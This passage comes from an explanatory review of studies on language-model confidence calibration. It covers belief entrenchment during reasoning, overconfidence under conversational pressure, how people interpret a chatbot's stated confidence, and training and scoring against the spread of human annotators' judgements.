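These tests score a model's choices, and a model can choose the best flight even when the probability it states is badly wrong. Qiu and colleagues partly addressed this by asking the models to rate each preference from 1 to 5, and found that the fine-tuned models' ratings led to better recommendations. They fine-tuned only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and left open whether larger models or reasoning models would benefit.

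### Predictable changes during reasoning

The martingale property gives researchers a way to test revision without an answer key. Suppose a model begins with 80% confidence in one group of claims and 40% in another, and after reasoning the averages are 84% and 36%. Anyone who knew the starting confidence could have predicted the direction of the change. To measure this, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a line:

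change in confidence = slope × starting confidence + constant

Here the slope is 8/40, or 0.2, while an ideal reasoner's slope is zero. A positive slope means that high confidences tend to rise and low ones to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

The study tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and decisions about whether to accept research papers. With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.04 per reasoning step for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. A prompt that asked for critical thinking barely reduced the slope. But when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero.

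In forecasting, the setups with slopes further from zero tended to have worse Brier scores, which suggests that the slope measures a real fault. The study couldn't establish the same link for paper decisions. Its measure of confidence is also open to doubt, because a separate model rated how confident each passage sounded. Reasoning usually ends with a conclusion, which sounds firmer than the deliberation before it, so some of the apparent entrenchment may come from wording rather than increased confidence.

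A slope of zero doesn't establish good reasoning either, because a model that ignored all evidence and never changed its confidence would also get this perfect score.

*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids the rating problem by using the probabilities a model gives to multiple-choice options. It compares the model's current prediction with the predictions the model makes after generating several more steps. Training the model to keep these predictions consistent greatly reduced the drift between them, though consistent predictions can still be wrong.

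### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two models to state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. The target for the first was the share of attempts at the question that the model got right, because it had seen only the question at that point. If 24 of 32 attempts were right, the target was 75% in every attempt. The second confidence had a target of 100% for a right answer and 0% for a wrong one.

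On new maths problems, CALIBER's final confidence had an ECE of 0.028 with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.059 for the best method that asked for confidence only once. At 30 billion parameters the ECEs were 0.022 and 0.023, but the other method gave nearly constant confidence and had an AUROC of 0.51, compared with 0.80 for CALIBER.

The published results cover mainly the final confidence. Combining the average confidences for right and wrong answers shows how the first one performed.

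| Model and questions | Confidence before reasoning | Confidence after answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| 30B, maths | 93% | 83% | 82% |
| 30B, graduate-level science | 89% | 59% | 58% |
| 30B, trivia | 89% | 68% | 57% |

In maths, the smaller model's confidence was close to its accuracy both before and after reasoning. The larger model's initial confidence was near 90% on every kind of question, so it was of little use for deciding whether to run the model. Reasoning then lowered the larger model's confidence by 10 to 30 points, even when its answers were right.

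That fall was predictable, and an ideal reasoner's confidence would not change predictably. The fall was still an improvement, because the starting confidence was too high. A predictable change therefore shows that something is wrong, but not whether the earlier or the later confidence is at fault. The slope that He and colleagues use can miss such a fall entirely, because a drop of the same size on every question changes only the constant.

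Reasoning also helped the larger model separate right answers from wrong ones. In maths, its average confidence before reasoning was 94% on questions it went on to get right and 91% on the others. After reasoning, the averages were 87% and 65%.

Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets to test whether the choice of targets mattered. This raised the ECE of both models on the three question sets outside maths. The larger model's ECE on trivia, for example, rose from 0.11 to 0.26. On maths, the smaller model did slightly better with the targets swapped. The comparison is less reliable for the larger model because its swapped run reportedly spent 400 of its 500 steps on the first stage of training, whereas its normal run spent 100.

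### Estimating a score afterwards

People can also judge how well they did on a whole test. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to predict their score before a task and estimate it afterwards. One task was to identify 20 quick sketches, and another was to answer 22 trivia questions with two options each. Participants received feedback on a few practice items but none during the main task.

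| Participants and task | Predicted score | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, sketches | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4, sketches | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, sketches | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| People, trivia | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o, trivia | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |

On the sketches, people's estimates moved towards their real scores, while both chatbots became more overconfident. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in 20, then estimated that it had identified 14. Bittel's article for Carnegie Mellon University, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, quotes Cash's example of someone who predicts 18 right answers, gets 15 and then estimates 16.

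The trivia results don't fit that pattern. People's predictions had been about right, but they lowered their estimates after answering and became underconfident, and their average error didn't improve. The evidence that people learn from performing a task therefore comes mainly from the sketches, where they could probably tell when a drawing had baffled them. ChatGPT-4o still clearly failed on trivia, since its estimate was more than three points too high and barely changed after it attempted 22 questions.

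### Pressure without evidence

In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured ECE separately at each turn of a conversation. After a model answered a factual question, they replied with one of eight messages chosen at random. Some expressed doubt, one claimed that most people would disagree, one called the answer stupid and one suggested a different answer. They continued until the model changed its answer or the conversation reached five turns.

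Meta's Llama 3.1 8B became much more overconfident on the TriviaQA trivia questions, and its ECE rose from 0.064 at the first turn to 0.264 at the second. In initial tests on three question sets, the model had replaced a right answer with a wrong one in an average of 24% of the conversations in which its confidence increased. Gemma 2 9B's ECE on TriviaQA rose less, from 0.102 to 0.155.

The researchers told the models to reply in one to four words, which left no room for written reasoning. The models therefore changed their answers in response to the messages without any visible reconsideration.

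Their correction is a small two-layer network that reads the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained the network on conversations about 800 questions and left the language model unchanged. For each turn, they grouped answers by the model's original confidence and used each group's success rate as the target. If answers with about 90% confidence at the second turn were right 60% of the time, the network learned to give them about 60% confidence. This lowered Llama's second-turn ECE to 0.023.

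In one example, the corrected confidence in "Henry IV" as the first monarch of the House of Lancaster rose from 65% to 75% as the model repeated the answer despite two objections. When it then gave a different, wrong name, the confidence fell to 44%. The rise may be justified if models abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones, because repeating an answer after an objection is then evidence that the answer is right.

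The method needs access to hidden states, so outside users can't apply it to closed models, and it gives only one confidence for a reply that may contain many claims. Calibration also improved more than usefulness did. Over all turns on TriviaQA, Llama's Brier score fell only from 0.222 to 0.200.

A simpler remedy may provide much of the benefit. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the token probabilities of Llama's second-turn answers from the original question alone, the ECE was 0.081. The objections had inflated the probability of whatever the model said next, and leaving them out of the calculation removed most of the error. This worked less well for Qwen2.5 7B, whose ECE was still 0.247.

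### Agents in long tasks

An agent may revise its beliefs dozens of times before anyone checks the result. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tested models that had to infer hidden facts, such as an opponent's type of strategy, from a series of moves. It measured how strongly each model's changes in belief correlated with the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. In the early rounds, beliefs read from the models' internal states followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs they stated. Both followed it less closely as the interaction went on.

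The correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the changes. An agent that always changed its confidence by twice as much as it should, measured on a suitable scale, would still have a perfect correlation, so this test could miss the kind of overreaction that Kumaran and colleagues found.

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the slope test to agents that make a series of decisions, and treats a negative slope as a sign of overreaction. It warns that errors in measuring belief can produce a negative slope even in a perfectly rational agent. Suppose an agent's confidence stays at 60%, but the measurement sometimes reads 70% and sometimes 50%. On average, the reading will fall after a 70% and rise after a 50%, so the agent will seem to keep reversing itself. Because random measurement error pushes the slope down, it is unlikely to explain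 the positive slopes in *Martingale Score*, which indicate entrenchment.

The order of the evidence can matter too. A Bayesian reaches the same confidence in any order if the observations are interchangeable, but *Everything Is Prediction* reports that reordering the examples in a prompt changes language models' predictions. An agent that reads ten search results could therefore end with a different confidence if the search engine ranked them differently.

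### Scripted and real conversations

A script lets researchers repeat the same question with one thing changed. This let Kumaran and colleagues attribute a 21-point gap to whether the model could see its first answer, an effect they could not have isolated from ordinary chats. But they invented the adviser's stated accuracy, and its choices depended on the experimental condition, because there was no real adviser. The experiment can therefore be used to compare the model's changes with Bayes' rule, but it can't show whether taking advice would make the model's answers more accurate.

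Real users also probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues sent their scripted objections whether or not the answer was right. The ideal response to the script was therefore to ignore most of the objections. Suppose real users object to 10% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. An objection then has a likelihood ratio of one third, and it should lower a confidence of 80% to 57%, even if the user gives no reason. A model trained on the script to stay at 80% would be overconfident by 23 points on the answers that users questioned.

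On one of the question sets, the script suggested only wrong answers, so a model could learn to treat a user's suggestion as evidence against that answer. But a real user's suggestion can be good evidence, since the user may be an expert, paste in a document, or describe what they saw.

Many of these experiments used models released between 2023 and 2025, so current models may make larger or smaller errors. It would be useful to repeat the tests with simulated users who object to right and wrong answers at known rates, because researchers could then calculate how much each objection should change a model's confidence. To choose realistic rates, they would need records of real conversations in which someone later checked the answers.

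## Experiments on how people read a machine's confidence

A model's confidence is useful to people only if they understand it. Most users see only a chatbot's wording, and perhaps a percentage or label that the designers added. Researchers study how people interpret these signals by showing them a model's answers, asking how much they believe each one, and sometimes checking whether they rely on the correct ones.

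### The human-model calibration gap

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches the reader. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with a model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

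| Model | Model's accuracy | AUROC of model's internal confidence | AUROC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

When one answer was right and another wrong, the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right one about 75% of the time. People reading the models' explanations favoured the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in those probabilities.

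People's expected calibration error (ECE) was also much higher than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were highly confident in answers that were often wrong. Knowing a subject didn't seem to help. For GPT-3.5, the ECE was about 0.29 whether or not people expected to score above 50% on the topic themselves.

The choice of questions may exaggerate this calibration gap. The researchers picked questions that spread the models' confidence roughly evenly from low to high, so the models were wrong more often than many users would expect. A participant used to a chatbot that was usually right would look overconfident here for that reason alone. The selection is less likely to explain the gap in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence. The three models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models' explanations may show more or less of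 their uncertainty.

### Hedging and length

In a second experiment, 179 more people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each came in a long version, a short version, or one with no reasoning. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

People responded sensibly to the wording and were least likely to believe answers that expressed uncertainty. But they also believed longer explanations more, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence. If a model writes at equal length whether it is right or wrong, length has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence.

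The wording in this experiment had nothing to do with the model's internal confidence, so an explanation might include "I am not sure" even when the model was 90% confident. To estimate the effect of wording that reflects the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues set two cut-offs on that confidence and kept only the responses where the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer below the lower cut-off. People's calibration and discrimination were both better with these responses than with the ordinary explanations.

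This was a simulation, because no participant used a chatbot whose hedges consistently reflected its confidence. The real benefit could be larger if people learned to rely on such hedges, or smaller if they saw the same three phrases so often that they stopped noticing them.

Better-calibrated readers did not make better decisions. Participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Selecting the responses with matching wording did not raise participants' accuracy. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up, call a specialist or leave the question blank, but these participants could only make their own guess.

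### What people take "likely" to mean

"I am not sure" lowers people's confidence, but how much depends on the reader and the subject. In *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people assigned probabilities to 41 words and phrases. "Quite likely" came out at 0.79 and "quite unlikely" at 0.11, though it would have been 0.21 if the two phrases were symmetric.

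Ulmer and colleagues, whose review gives the range of 17% to 89% for "possible", put the average interpretation at 42%. They also describe experiments in which context changed how people read the same phrase. People took it to mean a higher probability when the event was common. When researchers held the frequency constant, people gave higher probabilities to events with more serious consequences. A patient who reads that a rash and liver failure are both "unlikely" may therefore assign them different probabilities, even if the writer meant the same one.

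Language models interpret phrases such as "likely" somewhat differently from people. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 123 people from an earlier survey on 17 such phrases. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points for "likely" and 10 for "probable", but matched it for "almost certain" and "about even". Its estimates differed significantly from people's on 12 phrases, compared with 11 for the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4's median for "we doubt" also differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts.

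If a model uses "likely" to mean 70% and a physician takes it to mean 85%, the physician will accept an answer that falls below a 75% cut-off. Matching the model's usage to the median human reading wouldn't fully solve this, because people's readings vary so much. One of the researchers on the 2024 comparison wrote in Fortune (2026) that people have a shared, "if fuzzy", understanding of such words.

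That comparison tested how models interpret phrases someone else used. It doesn't establish how often a model's answers are right when the model itself calls them "likely", and *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models' uncertainty words don't consistently match their confidence. A model's poor choice of word and a reader's misreading of it can add up. For example, a model might say "likely" about answers that are right 60% of the time, while the reader takes the word to mean 80%.

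Some organisations publish tables that assign a range of probabilities to phrases such as "likely", but *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) notes that readers often ignore the tables. A chatbot could instead print the number beside the word, as in "likely (about 70%)".

### Percentages, labels and sources

A number removes the vagueness of "likely", but people still have to know what it measures. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, several of whom switched between meanings of a percentage during their interview. Most of the eight still preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence", because a number seemed more exact.

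The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least once a month. For health questions, 79% rated it important to know that a chatbot was unsure, compared with 42% for games and role-playing. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. People were more likely to search online or look at the sources.

In the experiment that followed, each of 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong; the wrong answer about the plant, for example, recommended watering it every day. Some screenshots had no indicator of reliability. Others had a high- or low-confidence label, the same label in a more prominent speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source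 icons with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

People who saw a display of confidence rated the answer's accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average when the display showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Their average ratings differed by almost exactly the same amount between right answers (3.77) and wrong ones (3.62). Both effects are small, and even answers shown with low confidence were rated above the middle of the scale on average. Plain labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages.

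The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of display no longer made a significant difference to trust, while the answer's correctness made a very large one. Displays may still be useful, because a confidence figure is meant to help people decide what to do before they know the truth. Once they know the answer, the figure adds nothing about that question.

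Participants rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others (3.60, against 3.73 for gardening and 3.75 for mathematics), regardless of how confidence was displayed. In Warren and colleagues' analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of high or low confidence didn't differ significantly between topics, although they suggest that confidence displays had weaker effects on medical answers. Each topic had only one question, and only the medical answer told readers to consult a professional. That advice may explain some of the scepticism.

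The effects may also have been small partly because of the task. Participants looked at a picture of someone else's conversation and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the display.

### Explanations or bare numbers

In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles in which the player chooses the panel that completes a pattern. The students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation.

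| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but their confidence rose only with the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy. Extra length had a similar effect in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues.

The second experiment had 100 students in five groups, one of which worked without AI. Each student solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. The four groups with AI were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the group without it. The four groups didn't differ significantly from one another.

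The groups seemed to differ more in how well they handled the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, students who saw a written explanation rejected its answer and found the right one 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the AI's probability for each option. Each group had 20 students, and each student saw four wrong answers, so these rates correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The difference across all four AI groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

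The two groups also may not have seen the same mistakes, because the written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles. One model's errors may have been easier to spot. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the paper's first version was titled "The Persuasion Paradox" and claimed that fluent explanations systematically increase reliance on AI. The revised version concludes only that the best kind of support depends on the task.

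The third experiment gives good reason for that change. Another 80 students answered logic questions from the law school admission test with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six out of ten questions.

| Help shown | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
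| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanation clearly helped most, and it was the only help that made students more accurate than the AI alone. One plausible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument directly against the passage, whereas to check a verbal account of a visual pattern they must translate it back into shapes. The quality of the probabilities also differed. ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so they were a poor guide to when students should overrule it. The comparison can't separate these causes, because the task and the models changed together.

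### Overall accuracy and the case at hand

Designers can also tell users how often a system has been right in the past. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people judged from census details whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000. One group had no help. The other four saw suggestions from a program that was right in 32 of the 40 cases, and these groups differed in the information they got about its reliability. Everyone learned after each decision whether it was correct.

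| Help shown | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion, with overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% |
| Suggestion, with overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |
| Suggestion, with the program's confidence in this case | 82.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without help, making one or two more correct decisions in 40. The overall accuracy was the same for every suggestion, so it couldn't help anyone choose between cases.

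*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which a model's stated and observed accuracy substantially affected people's trust, but the confidence attached to each prediction had little effect. High overall accuracy can make people trust every suggestion more, including the wrong ones, without improving their decisions.

The program was wrong on eight cases, which the researchers had chosen so that the displayed confidence was suitably low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. People who saw either kind of case-by-case information followed fewer of the low-confidence wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggestion, but more of the high-confidence ones. They were reading the numbers correctly, so they trusted the program too much when its displayed confidence was too high.

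Gurney, Behzad and colleagues (2026) retell this experiment for physicians in *Beyond Confidence Scores*. They credit the improvement to accuracy on similar cases, which they call especially valuable when the AI was confident but wrong. The original results support this less strongly. The plain confidence score led to slightly more correct decisions, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they followed confident errors. Accuracy on similar cases may still be easier to explain to a physician, since it describes a record that someone can check.

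### Giving up "I don't know"

Most of these experiments required people to choose an answer, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Some could consult a model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it almost always got these questions wrong.

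In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access to it. In a repeat, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and some of them earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Average confidence | Correct |
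|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 30 | 28% |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 76 | 10% |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 38 | 33% |
| AI available, payment | 2% | 74 | 17% |

The confidence ratings of unpaid people without AI, read as percentages, almost exactly matched their accuracy on average. With AI available, unpaid people were overconfident by 66 percentage points. Payment reduced that to 57 points, mostly because people consulted the AI less and got more answers right.

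Payment had a clearer effect when people were reminded of it before every question, raising the share of declined answers from 2% to 8% for people with AI and from 32% to 41% for people without it. The reported rates imply that people with AI still lost about 6 cents per question on average, against half a cent for the others, although declining every question would have cost nothing. Without payment, the share of declined answers fell from 35% to 1% when the advice appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results.

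Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on the advice can't have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know this. When the researchers tried newer models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to such models could reasonably have trusted the advice. The experiments do establish that people couldn't tell when the advice was bad, and that seeing an answer removed most of the doubt they would otherwise have expressed. The researchers haven't yet tested whether advice that is usually right reduces "I don't know" responses by as much.

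### Trust after a confident error

People can adjust their trust when they later learn whether an answer was right. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale when participants learned that the answer was right, and fell by 1.42 points when they learned that it was wrong. It fell furthest after wrong answers shown with high confidence. Part of this extra fall may simply reflect a higher starting point, since confident displays had made people think better of the answers.

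*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that, over a series of answers, confidently wrong ones markedly reduced trust, and that as few as five miscalibrated answers affected how people used the system afterwards. When the errors were confined to one type of question, people lost trust mainly in answers of that type. This is a sensible response, similar to checking a system's calibration separately for law and arithmetic.

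Bayes' rule can justify losing trust in a machine quickly and regaining it slowly. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a chatbot's "95%" answers are right 95% of the time or only 60% of the time. An error is eight times as likely if the lower rate is the true one (40% against 5%), so a single error should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50% to 89%. A right answer is only about 1.6 times as likely under the higher rate, so the user would need five right answers in a row to return to even odds.

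Losing trust in a system can still worsen performance when the system is better than its user on average. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that after an AI's advice made someone's estimate worse, their trust fell and their error on the next task increased. These analyses were exploratory, so they can't establish that the lost trust caused the worse performance. Over the whole series, feedback on outcomes generally increased both trust and performance.

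Without feedback on an AI assistant's accuracy, people may not adjust their trust in it at all. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed a series of questions with an assistant. When participants weren't told the right answers, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them as well as one that had always been right. Assistants were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only in interactive conversations with people who were already confident of the true answer. That advantage doesn't protect people who consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

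### Laboratory tasks and everyday use

Feedback is one of the main differences between these experiments. Behzad and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, so people could learn how reliable the confidence numbers were. Someone who asks a chatbot about a film or a legal deadline may never find out whether the answer was right, so the modest benefit of showing confidence could be smaller outside the laboratory.

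Also, nobody in these experiments faced a serious loss. Losing 10 cents is trivial compared with taking a wrong dose of medicine, and people might check much more carefully when their health is involved. The survey by Warren and colleagues gives some support for this, since 39% of respondents said that important or high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. But people may overstate how much they check.

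Expertise doesn't automatically solve the problem. MIT IDE's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) describes disappointing results when the researcher Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists. Radiologists have specialist knowledge that Steyvers and colleagues' participants lacked, but they still have to judge when to trust that knowledge over the machine's answer.

A competition is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because players choose when to ask for help and want to win. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and Hou (2026) studied teams of people and AI agents in a question-answering game. The teams did better than either people or AI alone. They failed to use correct AI suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and followed misleading ones in 1.7%. But when a person and the AI disagreed, the AI's reported confidence was close to useless for telling whether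 the AI was right. Players needed it most in those cases, since confidence matters less when they already agree with the AI.

People do push back in real conversations with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examined 250,000 conversations and found that when users ran into trouble, they took active steps to deal with it 78.7% of the time. Of the conversations in which users corrected a factual error by the AI, 76.8% had a productive outcome.

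Researchers can't tell from those records how often users accept a confident error, because an unnoticed error leaves no sign of trouble. A person who believed the chatbot's wrong answer about the cartoon turtle's colour would thank it and leave. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to check a random sample of accepted answers and how much confidence each one conveyed.

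## Studies that take human judgement as the target

For some questions, the only available standard of correctness is human judgement. People often disagree about whether a comment is sarcastic, for example. Researchers usually treat the majority's answer as correct and discard the rest. The minority's answers also carry information, so some researchers train and score systems on the full distribution of answers.

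### Training on the spread of answers

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 human judgements of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection for image classifiers. About 51 people judged each photograph, choosing one of ten categories, such as cat, dog or ship. The photographs are only 32 pixels square, so some are hard to make out.

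Suppose 60% of people call a photograph a cat and 40% call it a dog. Ordinary training uses the single label "cat", and the log score keeps improving as the model's confidence in "cat" approaches 100%. Peterson and colleagues instead used

log score = −Σ h ln p, summed over the categories

where h is the share of people who chose a category and p is the model's probability for it. The score is lowest when p equals h. Here, 60% confidence in "cat" scores 0.67 and 99% confidence scores 1.85.

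Eight kinds of image network were trained on the spreads of human labels and, for comparison, on CIFAR-10's original labels. Training on the spreads raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar photographs, where the right answer for a zebra was "horse". It also made the networks much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

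Part of the benefit came from training on information about which photographs people disagree on. For one network, VGG, the log score against people's answers (lower is better) was 0.54 after further training on the original labels. It was 0.42 after training with the same spread of answers for every photograph in a category, and 0.34 with each photograph's own spread. Using one person's answer, drawn at random, as the label worked almost as well, at 0.35.

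*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) points out that new human judgements can also correct the top label, so a model may improve because its labels are better, not because it has learned from disagreement. That seems to apply to the gain in accuracy here, since the comparison networks used the original labels. The study still found that models trained on the spread of human judgements matched people's uncertainty better than models trained on single labels or artificial spreads.

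### Calibration when people disagree

Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 between A and B on every item, and a model always gives A a probability of 0.6, matching the split exactly. If an evaluator counts the majority's answer as correct, A is right every time, so the model has 60% confidence, 100% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4. A model that always gave A a probability of 1 would have an ECE of 0, even though 40% of annotators chose B.

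Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem on real data in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. For each item, 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers tested the language model RoBERTa before and after temperature scaling, along with a hypothetical model that reports the exact share of people who chose each answer.

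| Model | Accuracy against the majority | ECE | Average distance from human shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 74% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa after temperature scaling | 74% | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Exact human shares | 100% | 0.25 | 0 |

The last column is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares. If people split 60–30–10 and the model gives 80–15–5, the distance is 0.2. Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but barely brought its probabilities closer to the human shares. It produced fewer very bad mismatches but also fewer nearly perfect matches. The dataset exaggerates how often this matters, because it includes only items on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed.

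The title's advice is too broad, because the problem is the choice of target rather than ECE itself. In the example, a confidence of 0.6 is too low for predicting what the majority will say, but it matches the 60% chance that one randomly chosen annotator will say A, so the ECE for that target is 0.

Suppose 80% of people choose A on half the items and 40% choose it on the other half. If a model gives A a probability of 0.6 on every item, the distance measure detects the error but ECE does not, even with random annotators.

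Baan and colleagues also call their distance a proper scoring rule, but it is proper only if the share of people choosing each label is known. With one annotator per item, the distance rewards overconfidence because it doesn't square the differences.

### How many annotators it takes

Recalibrating a model on majority labels makes it overconfident on items where annotators disagree. In the 60–40 example, the majority label is always A, so the best-fitting temperature pushes the model's confidence from 60% towards 100%. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) shows that this bias grows as annotators disagree more. Fitting the temperature to one randomly chosen annotation per item worked as well as using the full distribution of annotations. In the example, the chosen annotation would be A 60% of the time, so the best temperature would leave the confidence at 60%.

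*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) tested models that rate the severity of cyberbullying, using five annotators' labels for each comment. Adjusting a trained model's probabilities with a formula of only 12 parameters recovered most of the match to the spread of the annotators' labels, without retraining.

A model can match the overall amount of disagreement without identifying the comments that cause it. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) found that a few annotators per item are enough to match that amount, but ranking items by how much annotators disagree about them takes many. Softening every label by the same amount could not recover that ranking.

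Small panels of annotators struggle to measure disagreement. If the population splits 60–40 on an item, five annotators will be unanimous about 9% of the time, and if it splits 90–10, they will disagree about 41% of the time. A moderator who wants to send the most divisive comments to a second reader therefore needs more than five labels for each training comment.

### When a vote is evidence and when it is the answer

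Suppose 30 of 50 people say a blurred photograph shows a cat and 20 say it shows a dog. A model predicting the next person's answer should give "cat" a probability of about 60%. But the photograph shows one animal, and the right confidence that it is a cat can be very different.

How confident to be in "cat" after a 30–20 vote over "dog" depends on whether people judged independently, which the split alone doesn't show. Suppose cats and dogs were equally likely at the start, and each person has a 60% chance of naming the right animal. If the votes are independent, each vote for "cat" multiplies the odds of a cat by 1.5 and each vote for "dog" divides them by 1.5, so the ten extra votes for "cat" give odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%. If the same misleading shadow influenced everyone, the 50 votes might be worth little more than one, and the confidence should stay near 60%.

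*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when uncertainty is genuine, the spread of annotations is the ground truth. The argument is convincing for politeness, one of the paper's examples. If a third of readers find a message rude, no further fact about the message makes them wrong, and a writer may want to know that share. The argument is much less convincing for the photograph, where people's votes are evidence about something that doesn't depend on how they vote.

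Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, takes a similar position on a radiologist who is 70% confident that a scan shows cancer. His measure is the same as ECE except that it replaces the share of positive outcomes in each bin with the average probability in the labels. In the 60–40 example, this correctly gives an error of 0. He also proves that converting probabilities to yes-or-no labels with a cut-off leaves a perfect model with an error that more data can't remove.

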